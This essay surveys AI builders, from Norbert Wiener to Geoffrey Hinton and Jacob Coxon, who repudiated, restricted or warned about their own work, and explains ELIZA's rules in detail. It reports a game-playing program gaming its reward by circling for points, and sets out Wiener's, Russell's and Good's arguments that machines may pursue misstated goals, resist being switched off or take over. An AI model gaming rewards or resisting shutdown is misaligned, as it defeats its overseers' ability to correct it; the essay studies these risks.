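# AI builders who turned against their own work, and what changed their minds

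## Who turned against their own AI work, and what counts as turning?

In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, creator of a popular program for finding objects in pictures, wrote on Twitter that he had given up computer vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and its effect on privacy (The Decoder, *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

Redmon belongs to a small group of people who built artificial intelligence (AI), or the theory behind it, and then publicly rejected, abandoned or restricted what they had made. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, an early example, refused in 1947 to pass his wartime research to an engineer working on missiles. One of the latest is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were racing towards machines far more capable than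 people, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports. Between 1947 and 2026 the field got its name, at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, changed its basic method and became an industry. The complaints also changed: Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, had decided by 1960 that his field's goal was out of reach, while Coxon worried that the companies were getting close to theirs.

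### Two ways of building AI

Most of these builders came from one of two traditions, and their later objections depended a good deal on which one.

In the first, a programmer writes the rules. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s, is a very simple example. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* explains how it worked. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords such as "you" or "I", and each keyword had a rule for rewording the sentence. One rule changed "I am" to "How long have you been" and repeated whatever words came next, regardless of their meaning. When no rule applied, ELIZA printed a stock phrase such as "please go on".

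Other programs of the kind were far more ambitious. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT in the late 1960s, wrote SHRDLU, which could hold a simple dialogue about a small world of toy blocks. SHRDLU followed what The Outline's interview with Winograd, *Is artificial intelligence going off the rails?*, calls the representational approach, the idea that symbolic logic can capture thought, so that a mind is a device for operating on symbols by formal rules. One advantage of rules is that the programmer can look up why the program gave a particular answer. But somebody has to write down everything the program needs to know, which Winograd could do for blocks.

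The second tradition leaves the rules out. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. These strengths are numbers called weights, and together they store what the network has learned. In the most common form of training, the network makes a guess about an example, and a procedure compares the guess with the right answer, works out how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes before moving on to the next example. The usual technique for working out the changes is back-propagation, and Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, attributes Hinton's fame partly to his fundamental research on it.

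A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict and produce language. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, one of the first to attract wide notice. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and was trained only to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages, given all the words before it. It learned to translate and summarise without any rules written for those tasks, but did both much worse than the best systems for them.

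In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton said that people write the program that determines how a network learns, but the finished system has extracted its structure from the data: "It's not something that anybody programmed." A builder can therefore make a working network without knowing exactly how it works or what else it can do.

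For decades most AI researchers preferred rule-based systems. Hinton recalls that almost everybody in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that journals effectively refused to publish papers on them. Winograd's explanation is that neural networks existed in the 1960s but made no progress because computers weren't powerful enough. Both may be right. Neural networks later became the dominant approach, and all the systems that builders have turned against since 2019 are neural networks. One example is Redmon's program YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which draws a labelled box around each object in a picture. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) reported in *YOLOv3* that the third version took 22 thousandths of a second to process a small image, fast enough to follow live video. That speed is as useful to anyone running surveillance cameras as it is to a biologist counting zebras.

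Wiener fits neither tradition. He founded cybernetics, which Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* defines as the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine. His war work included a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. The term "artificial intelligence" did not exist in 1947, but Wiener matters here as a founder of theory about machines that steer themselves.

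### Builders, and four kinds of turn

A builder is someone who designed or trained an AI system, or who founded a method, dataset or research programme that others built on. This wide definition includes Hinton, whose research underlies most of current AI, and Coxon, who spent three years researching how to train models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. It also includes Bar-Hillel, who is not known for any one program. According to Fandom's *Yehoshua Bar-Hillel*, he was the first academic to work full-time on machine translation, and he organised the field's first international conference in 1952.

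A reversal is a builder's public change of position on the worth or safety of work they had advanced. There are four kinds of reversal.

*Moral repudiation* means rejecting one's own work because of what it does or how people use it, even if it works. Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. Redmon's case is similar because nobody doubted that YOLO could find objects in pictures.

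*Technical repudiation* means rejecting one's own method because one has come to think it cannot reach its goal. Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) called such translation "just a dream" for the foreseeable future, because even very simple sentences can require knowledge of the world that no one knew how to give a machine. He had no moral objection to machine translation. He wanted his colleagues to settle for machines that would share the work with a human editor, and to get on with building them.

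*Restriction* means withholding, delaying or withdrawing a model, dataset or result, without necessarily rejecting it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, and released a much smaller version instead.

A *risk warning* is a public statement that work the speaker helped to advance may cause grave harm. Hinton, Coxon and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, have all issued such warnings. They mainly fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human intentions.

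These four are easy to confuse, and people confuse them most often with Hinton. When he left Google in May 2023 and spoke to the *New York Times*, Newser's summary of the interview compared him to Victor Frankenstein and reported that he regretted what he had done. Eighteen months later, he clarified to reporters in Stockholm that he felt no guilty regret, meaning the kind that comes from doing something one knew at the time to be wrong. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He repeated the point a year later, in remarks quoted by Sun (2025), and explained that he had expected AI to be mainly good and had not been very aware of the risks.

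Hinton became alarmed because neural networks worked so well, and he has not concluded that they were the wrong method either. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said of whether machines would become more intelligent than people, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He is therefore warning of a risk without repudiating his work in either sense, though he has moved closer to doing so. In November 2026 he said it could turn out that humans would have been better off never developing AI, according to *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026). He appears to hold roughly that view while still thinking his original decision was reasonable given what he knew.

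Winograd left a method because he thought it was mistaken, and danger had little to do with it. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and the Chilean political philosopher Fernando Flores attacked the representational approach on philosophical grounds, but they did not deny that AI was possible. Winograd told The Outline that nothing goes on in his head that isn't physical, so in principle a machine reproducing the same physical structure could be just like a person. In that much later interview he also voiced worries about jobs and automated decisions, but these were not the argument he gave for leaving. He went on to work on computers that assist people instead of replacing them.

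Developers can restrict access to a model without changing their minds about building it. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, it ended the announcement by inviting readers excited about building language models to apply for jobs. It later released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

One person can also turn in two ways at once. Wiener's reply to the missile engineer, printed in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), was both a moral repudiation and a restriction. He refused to supply his paper and added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the refusal was mostly a gesture, since the engineer could get the paper from the government.

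### The main cases

The years in the table are those of the public statement or act that marks each turn.

| Who | What they built | Year | Kind of turn | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener | Cybernetics; a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun | 1947 | Moral repudiation and restriction | Guided missiles would serve only to kill civilians |
| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel | Early research programme in machine translation | 1960 | Technical repudiation | Good translation needs knowledge that machines lack |
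| Joseph Weizenbaum | ELIZA, the first chatbot | 1976 | Moral repudiation | Computers should not do tasks that demand wisdom |
| Terry Winograd | SHRDLU, a program that conversed about toy blocks | 1986 | Technical repudiation | Formal symbols do not capture human understanding |
| The GPT-2 team at OpenAI | A language model | 2019 | Restriction | People might mass-produce deceptive or abusive text |
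| Joseph Redmon | YOLO, a fast object detector | 2020 | Moral repudiation | Military uses and loss of privacy |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Learning methods for neural networks | 2023 | Risk warning | Machines may soon be smarter than people, who may lose control |
| Yoshua Bengio | Learning methods for neural networks | 2023 | Risk warning | People may lose control of advanced AI |
| Jacob Coxon | Research on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2026 | Risk warning | Companies are racing and will cut corners on safety |

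Both technical repudiations come from the decades of hand-written rules, and all three risk warnings come from people who worked on neural networks. Nine hand-picked cases cannot prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect. Someone who writes rules for a living runs into the limits of rules every day, while someone who trains a network may find that it does more than they planned.

The dates are less exact than they look in a table. Bar-Hillel was already stressing the "unreasonableness" of the aim in February 1959, in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* for the US Navy's research office. Winograd and Flores wrote most of their book in the late 1970s. (The Outline describes Winograd as the first true pioneer to desert the field, which overlooks both Bar-Hillel and Weizenbaum.) Redmon closed his 2018 report on YOLO with sour jokes about what Google, Facebook and the military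 would do with object detectors, and disclosed in a footnote that Google and the US Navy's research office were funding his work. About two years later, he announced that he had stopped.

Redmon has since returned to AI research. In *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, Redmon (2026) says he is a research scientist at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, where he works on machine learning for environmental and humanitarian groups. This doesn't much contradict his earlier objection, which was to how computer vision was being used.

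The table includes people who built something relevant and publicly changed their position on it. The GPT-2 team only loosely counts as having changed position, since OpenAI had said in its charter nearly a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. Coxon's case is also less clear than that of Hinton, who can name the belief he gave up. The visible change in Coxon was that he was no longer willing to continue the work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his breaking point was the pressure to win, combined with models becoming harder to monitor.

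The best-known person the two conditions exclude is Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher who attacked AI from the mid-1960s onwards and published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. His arguments have much in common with Winograd's, and both men drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. But Dreyfus had never built an AI system or believed in the programme he criticised. This doesn't weaken his arguments, but it means his career can't show what makes a builder give up a belief after years of work based on it.

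The nine are not a random sample of builders, or even of builders with doubts, because some cases are more likely to be noticed than others. People remember a Nobel laureate who changes his mind but never hear of the engineer who quietly moves to another industry. Attention varies widely even among those who speak up. Fortune (2026) counted more than 100 million views of Coxon's post within days. Jan Leike's May 2024 post resigning from OpenAI, which Fortune calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post resigning from Anthropic drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

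Some builders share the fear but stay in their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. While working there, he publicly replied that Coxon was correct, as Nolan reports, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

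## Who turned because of an argument about machines that did not yet exist?

Coxon and Hubinger worked on the kind of models they came to fear. Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell each came to fear machines far more capable than any then running, mainly by reasoning about them. Critics could always reply that the danger was hypothetical, so the case for these fears depends heavily on whether the reasoning is sound.

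### Wiener before 1960

Wiener's first refusal concerned weapons that engineers were already building. During the war he had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes many seconds to reach a plane, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be. Wiener treated the flight path as a statistical series and estimated the plane's future position as a weighted sum of its past positions, choosing the weights that minimised the average squared error. He set out the mathematics in a February 1942 report for the government's National Defense Research Committee.

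The atomic bomb changed how Wiener saw such work, according to *Reintroducing Wiener* in Technology and Society. In his 1947 letter to the missile engineer, he wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He didn't want the military to decide what stayed secret either, because he thought its wartime restrictions would eventually kill science if they continued in peacetime. In *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, which was about right. A reference list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) shows that the 1942 report came out as an ordinary book in 1949. This was probably the paper the engineer wanted, in which case he had to wait two years.

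By then Wiener had seen that simply refusing to help was not enough. In August 1949 he turned down a large corporation that wanted advice on automatic control, and wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. The letter, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, describes a cheap, fast computer that would read instruments, drive machinery, and measure the results to correct its next move. Wiener expected this to lead to "the factory without employees" and an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years. He thought his silence would not prevent it, because the ideas were "very much in the air". He offered to back the union whether it chose to help build the machines and keep the profits for labour, or to try to suppress them.

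The union did neither. Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace workers with machines, and later moved towards job training and aid for distressed areas, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Wiener's forecast was partly right. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But in the long run, automation seems to have raised overall unemployment far less than those losses might suggest.

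### The argument of 1960

In 1952, Wiener did not yet think of machines as a threat in themselves. In a paper that year, he placed them far below the human organism in complexity and said that their dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The quotation comes from Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. By the end of the decade Wiener was much more worried, most likely because machines had begun to learn.

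In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always control it. His argument has three steps.

He began with learning. A simple program for playing checkers (draughts) gives each possible move a score, such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

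and plays the move with the highest score. The programmer chooses the features and also the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. A learning program stops from time to time, goes back over the record of past games, and works out which weights would have matched best with winning. Then it plays on with the new ones. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. The programmer still knows the features but no longer has an effective grasp of why the machine plays as it does. Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine sooner or later. His worry was that they would understand it too late.

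That led Wiener to the problem of speed. To control something, a person needs a way to change its course, such as an off switch, and needs to know when to use it early enough to act. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

Wiener's last point was about the purposes people give machines. He drew on W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He also imagined a machine trained on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country is lost. When people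 cannot interfere in time, he concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener had made the last step of this argument earliest, in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times* that the paper never ran. He warned there that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask", as Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts. On its own, this is a complaint about careless instructions, which people can correct. The problem is more serious when machines learn and act quickly, because people lose the chance to notice the mistake and fix it.

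Wiener also made a weaker argument, by analogy with slavery. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. This argument works only if the machine has wishes that can conflict with its owner's. The argument from misstated purposes doesn't require that, since the bottle factory has no wishes and ruins its owner by following instructions.

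### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known checkers program of the time, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

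Samuel knew that his program could beat him. In *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), he told *Fortune* magazine that it won through perfect memory and enormous speed, and used no technique that a person couldn't know. He expected programs that would rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines. But he said that someone would first have to show them how, and that person would have to understand intelligence better than the machine did, so human understanding would always stay ahead.

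This answers the slavery analogy quite well but does little against the argument from purposes. Wiener was describing exactly this kind of machine, one with no will that pursues the programmer's stated goal and whatever subsidiary goals follow from it. The fact that the program won by speed doesn't help much either, since speed was one of Wiener's worries.

The claim that understanding must come first was a serious reply to Wiener, but it has turned out to be wrong. People now build language models without knowing in any detail how the finished models work. Samuel acknowledged to Burck one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, perhaps built from units whose connections strengthen with success. He thought anyone building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. (Burck added an outside estimate that the parts would cost more than $1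 quintillion, but the article's own figures for cells, connections and prices give $1 trillion at most.) Modern neural networks are not copies of the brain, but they are much closer to this exception than to the machines Samuel thought people had to understand before building.

A 2016 experiment at OpenAI also directly supports Wiener's point about purposes. Researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat collecting points would also finish the race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. The boat crashed, caught fire and never finished, but it scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players. This was the victory on points that Wiener described, but it did no harm because the researchers could watch the boat and change the reward.

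Wiener's conclusion depends on people being unable to do that, and for most of the following decades they could. This is the best evidence for Samuel's view, written in 1981, that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears had been largely unjustified. Burck had objected in 1964 that similar warnings came from "supposition and extrapolation" and not from experience, which is a fair description of how Wiener reached his view. But Samuel was also extrapolating when he expressed confidence about the future, and Wiener better predicted how learning machines would develop.

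Wiener ended the *Science* paper by urging scientists to imagine where their work may lead, but he did not ask anyone to stop. He told U.S. News & World Report in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

### Good changes one word

I. J. Good, a British statistician, worked with Alan Turing to break German codes during the war and helped build and program some of the first electronic computers. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

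Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Later writers often stop there, but Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's sentence adds a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

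Barrat overstates this argument by calling it a proof. Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better. Suppose each generation's improvement is r times the size of the one before. If r is greater than 1, the improvements grow without limit. If r is one half, all the improvements after the first add up to no more than the first, and progress levels off. Good's premises don't determine r. The argument is a reason to take an explosion seriously, but people still disagree about r.

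Good wrote a short autobiography in the third person in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy after Good's death from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend. In it Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote that we "are lemmings".

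The reason Good gave was about people, and he did not withdraw any step of the argument for an intelligence explosion. In 1965 he had hoped for a machine docile enough to help its makers control it. By 1998 he seems to have stopped believing that competing countries would wait for one. The evidence is a brief private note, hedged with the word "suspects". It comes to us through Barrat, who was writing a book about AI as the end of the human era and was glad to find that Good agreed with him. I would conclude little from it except that Good had lost his optimism.

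### Yudkowsky and the plan to hurry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than people as soon as possible. He never produced a notable AI system, but he counts as a builder because he started a research programme on making such a machine safe, which many others took up.

He had two reasons for hurrying. One was fear of nanotechnology. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* reports that in 1999 he put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology above 70 percent, and expected a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. His other reason was philosophical, and he rebutted it himself in a 2008 post, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

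In 1997 his reasoning was roughly that people should act as if life has meaning, because if it has none, every outcome is worth zero and there is no reason to choose one action over another. People had failed for thousands of years to discover what that meaning is, so he thought they needed a superintelligence to find out. If the superintelligence decided to wipe out humanity, he reasoned, that would presumably be the right thing to do.

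The cancelling step is valid arithmetic, but at the end Yudkowsky assumed that whatever reasoning moved a sufficiently intelligent mind to act would also be what people mean by "right". Nothing supports this, since a machine could be extremely good at getting what it aims for and still aim for something worthless. He also didn't define "intelligence" or "meaning", arguing that earlier attempts at definition had gone badly.

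Yudkowsky took years to change his mind. By 2001 he had noticed that somebody would have to make the machine friendly, but he carried on. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he didn't look back at his 1997 designs and ask what they would really have done until late 2002. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he didn't know how to do this yet. He blames the delay partly on wanting to be able to say he was ready to start coding, and partly on not having grasped "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me".

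Yudkowsky is describing motivated reasoning, which means judging arguments by whether their conclusions are welcome. He says he was good at refuting other people but never applied that skill to his own position. His account is candid, but he wrote it six years later, and he admits that he doesn't trust his memory of the old arguments and can't bear to reread them.

Other AI researchers replied in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, thought that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful machine, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would lose the race and have no influence. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had ignored safety and which almost certainly would. Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added to a finished design, and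 that he had to stop looking at his rivals to see the problem at all. Legg's objection is strong, but the same reasoning keeps everyone in a race, whatever outcome they expect.

Yudkowsky's record gives some reason for caution about his later forecasts. The nanotechnology catastrophe he predicted did not happen, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* finds a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later wanted either to drop the post's overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or to defend it better. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims could be sound and still not justify the title's certainty.

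### Russell rewrites the textbook

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. It has been the field's standard textbook since 1995. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he rejected what he calls the standard model of AI, which he had taught to a generation of students. Under that model, people give a machine its objectives, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve them. For example, a route planner minimises travel time, and a game-playing program maximises its chance of winning.

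Russell makes the same complaint as Wiener, and *TASRA* (2023), a survey of AI risks that Russell wrote with Andrew Critch, credits Wiener with it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable machine may sacrifice that thing entirely for a small gain in what the objective measures. The machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective when off. Geoffrey Hinton has made a related argument about machines that seek control as a means to other goals.

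His replacement has three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner veto it, the bad cases become 0 and the expected value rises to 6.

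The example assumes an owner who can recognise a bad plan. If the owner makes mistakes, or the machine becomes nearly certain of what the owner wants, the advantage of waiting shrinks and can disappear. A machine that has confidently learned the wrong preferences has the same problem as the one in the bottle factory. People also disagree with each other and often act against their own interests, which makes their behaviour poor evidence of what they want. Russell discusses these difficulties at length in the book and doesn't claim to have solved them.

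By Stuart Russell's account, no accident or experiment changed his mind. The first edition of his textbook already had a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded, but it reached no firm conclusions. By 2013, he writes in *Human Compatible*, he had become convinced that this might be the most important question facing humanity. He told Natalie Wolchover of *Quanta Magazine* (2020) that the idea behind his alternative approach to AI came to him on the Paris Metro, while he was learning a Samuel Barber piece for his choir. It struck him that the quality of human experience was what mattered, and that the purpose of AI had to be tied to it.

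Russell doesn't fit neatly into one kind of reversal. Like Bar-Hillel and Winograd, he rejected a method, but he did so because he thought it might succeed. The fourth edition of the textbook, published in 2020, no longer assumes that the machine knows the true objective, though most of the algorithms in the book still need someone to supply an objective.

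## Why did the maker of ELIZA reject artificial intelligence, and how did its researchers answer him?

Joseph Weizenbaum's best-known worry arose from his chatbot ELIZA, which could do very little, whereas Wiener and Russell worried about machines that would be very good at the wrong task. ELIZA held no information about the subjects users discussed with it, but a surprising number of them did not seem to mind.

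### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA took its rules from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who mostly rephrases a patient's remarks as questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because one party in a psychiatric interview is free, in his words, "to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world" (quoted in Shrager, 2024, *ELIZA Reinterpreted*). A psychiatrist can ask to hear about the San Francisco fishing fleet without seeming ignorant to the patient.

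Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described two kinds of rules. Keywords trigger decomposition rules, which split the user's sentence into parts, and reassembly rules build a reply from those parts. In his printed sample conversation, the user types "You don't argue with me", which the program handles in four steps.

1. It reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script. Some entries are instructions to swap a word. "You" becomes "I" and "me" becomes "you", so the sentence is now "I don't argue with you".
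2. Some words are also keywords with rules of their own. Each keyword has a rank, and the highest rank wins. Here "you" is the only such keyword, so it wins by default.
3. The program goes down the list of patterns stored under "you" until one fits. The one that fits is anything, then "I", then anything, then "you". This cuts the sentence into four parts, of which the first is empty and the third is "don't argue with".
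4. The first template attached to that pattern is "Why do you think I … you". The program puts the third part in the gap and prints "Why do you think I don't argue with you".

When the same pattern fits again, the program uses the next template so that it doesn't immediately repeat itself. Ranks matter more when a sentence has several keywords. In "My boyfriend bought a computer", the word "my" has a rank of 2 and "computer" a rank of 50, so ELIZA would respond to "computer" instead of "my" and ask whether computers worry the user.

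None of these steps uses the meaning of "argue." If a user typed "You don't glorp with me," ELIZA would produce an equally fluent question about glorping.

The most impressive moment in the printed conversation, which reads like a therapist's insight, comes from another trick. ELIZA stored some of the sentences in which "my" was the winning keyword, and could bring one back when a later input had no keyword. Early on, the user says that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "bullies", which contains no keyword, and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here.

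### Three reactions

*Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the book that made Weizenbaum famous as a critic, describes three reactions to ELIZA that had disturbed him. Therapists suggested automated therapy programs, people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, and people believed that it had solved the problem of understanding natural language (University of St Andrews, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lecture slide).

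One of the therapists, Kenneth Colby, was a collaborator of Weizenbaum's. Colby was a psychiatrist at Stanford who used computers to model neurosis and paranoia. He had advised Weizenbaum on SLIP, the set of programming tools Weizenbaum later used to write ELIZA, and Weizenbaum thanked him in print in 1963. Colby wanted to use such programs on real patients. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, he argued that patients in state hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, and that a program they could use at any time would be better, whatever its drawbacks. In 1966 he and two colleagues suggested in a psychiatric journal that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

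Weizenbaum thought of DOCTOR as a parody of a therapist. In 1977 he wrote that its only power was to deceive, and that no humane therapy ought to rest on deception. He was comparing the program with the care patients ought to get, while Colby was comparing it with the very little they were getting.

Weizenbaum's later remarks about schools suggest how he might have answered Colby. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper, he said it was more comfortable to flood schools with computers than to ask why a child who can't read comes to school hungry. Similarly, a hospital with a computer therapy program would have less reason to hire therapists. That is a reasonable worry about policy, but it doesn't do much for a patient who has to wait until next month for an appointment.

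In the famous version of the story, the user who confided in the program was Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. In a later telling, he walked in on her and she behaved as if he had interrupted a private conversation. Weizenbaum took this as a sign that a brief encounter with a simple program could produce delusions in normal people, but her wish for privacy doesn't show that she was deluded. A person writing a diary also wants privacy, and she doesn't think that the diary understands her. Better evidence comes from the 1966 paper, where Weizenbaum remarked that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

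Weizenbaum had told readers that he had not solved language understanding, though some thought he had. His 1966 paper put ELIZA's "understanding" in quotation marks and discussed the limits on extending it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. He also argued that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike, a claim that later caused him trouble.

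### A shock, or something slower?

Weizenbaum was already suspicious of AI before he wrote ELIZA. The usual story, as the writer Nicholas Carr tells it in an essay on Edge, is instead that the response to ELIZA startled him and he became a critic after much soul-searching.

In 1962, while still working for General Electric, he published a short article about a program that played gomoku, or five in a row. He called it "How to make a computer appear intelligent", with the stress on "appear". According to the article, which Shrager reprints in part, the author of an artificially intelligent program sets out to fool some observers for some time. Weizenbaum even supplied a measure:

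success = share of observers fooled × time until they catch on

By this reasoning, he added, the programs with the highest IQs are those so complex, or so badly documented, that their own programmers lose track of them. At a RAND Corporation symposium in 1965, he called computers "potentially dangerous instruments" and said that computer people would have to learn to say "I will not do this". In the ELIZA paper of January 1966, he noted that people increasingly make important decisions in response to computer output. ELIZA shows how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding, he wrote, and "a certain danger lurks there".

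Shrager, who runs a website on ELIZA's history, goes further, arguing that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people come to credit a machine with understanding. In his view, Weizenbaum never intended it to be a chatbot. The full title of the 1966 paper calls it a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. The paper also proposes experiments, such as making ELIZA gradually worse to see when subjects stop believing in it. Researchers recently found a signed outline for a companion paper in Weizenbaum's archive at MIT. It opens with how people feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they typed.

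This is good evidence that Weizenbaum was interested in the question, but weaker evidence that he wrote the program because of it. He gave the historian Pamela McCorduck a simpler explanation, that he wanted to know whether simple rules could produce complex-seeming answers. In 1966 he also hoped that ELIZA would one day build up a picture of the user's beliefs and spot contradictions in it, which is what someone improving a conversation program would want. He never ran the experiments, although a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA for research on two-person communication. He may well have had both aims without separating them.

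Shrager also found that ELIZA became famous as AI through other versions of the program. Soon after the paper came out, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote one in Lisp, the language that AI researchers were taking up. The firm also built the core hardware of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's version spread across it between AI laboratories. A magazine for hobbyists printed a version in BASIC in 1977, just as home computers went on sale. Hardly anyone saw Weizenbaum's own program again until 2021. This history explains why people remember ELIZA as a primitive attempt at AI, but it can't explain the early reactions, since the ARPANET did not exist in 1966 and the secretary was using the original.

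Weizenbaum expected ELIZA to fool people, but he seems not to have expected them to stay fooled once it was explained. He had written in the 1966 paper that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". Yet seeing how ELIZA worked made no difference to his secretary.

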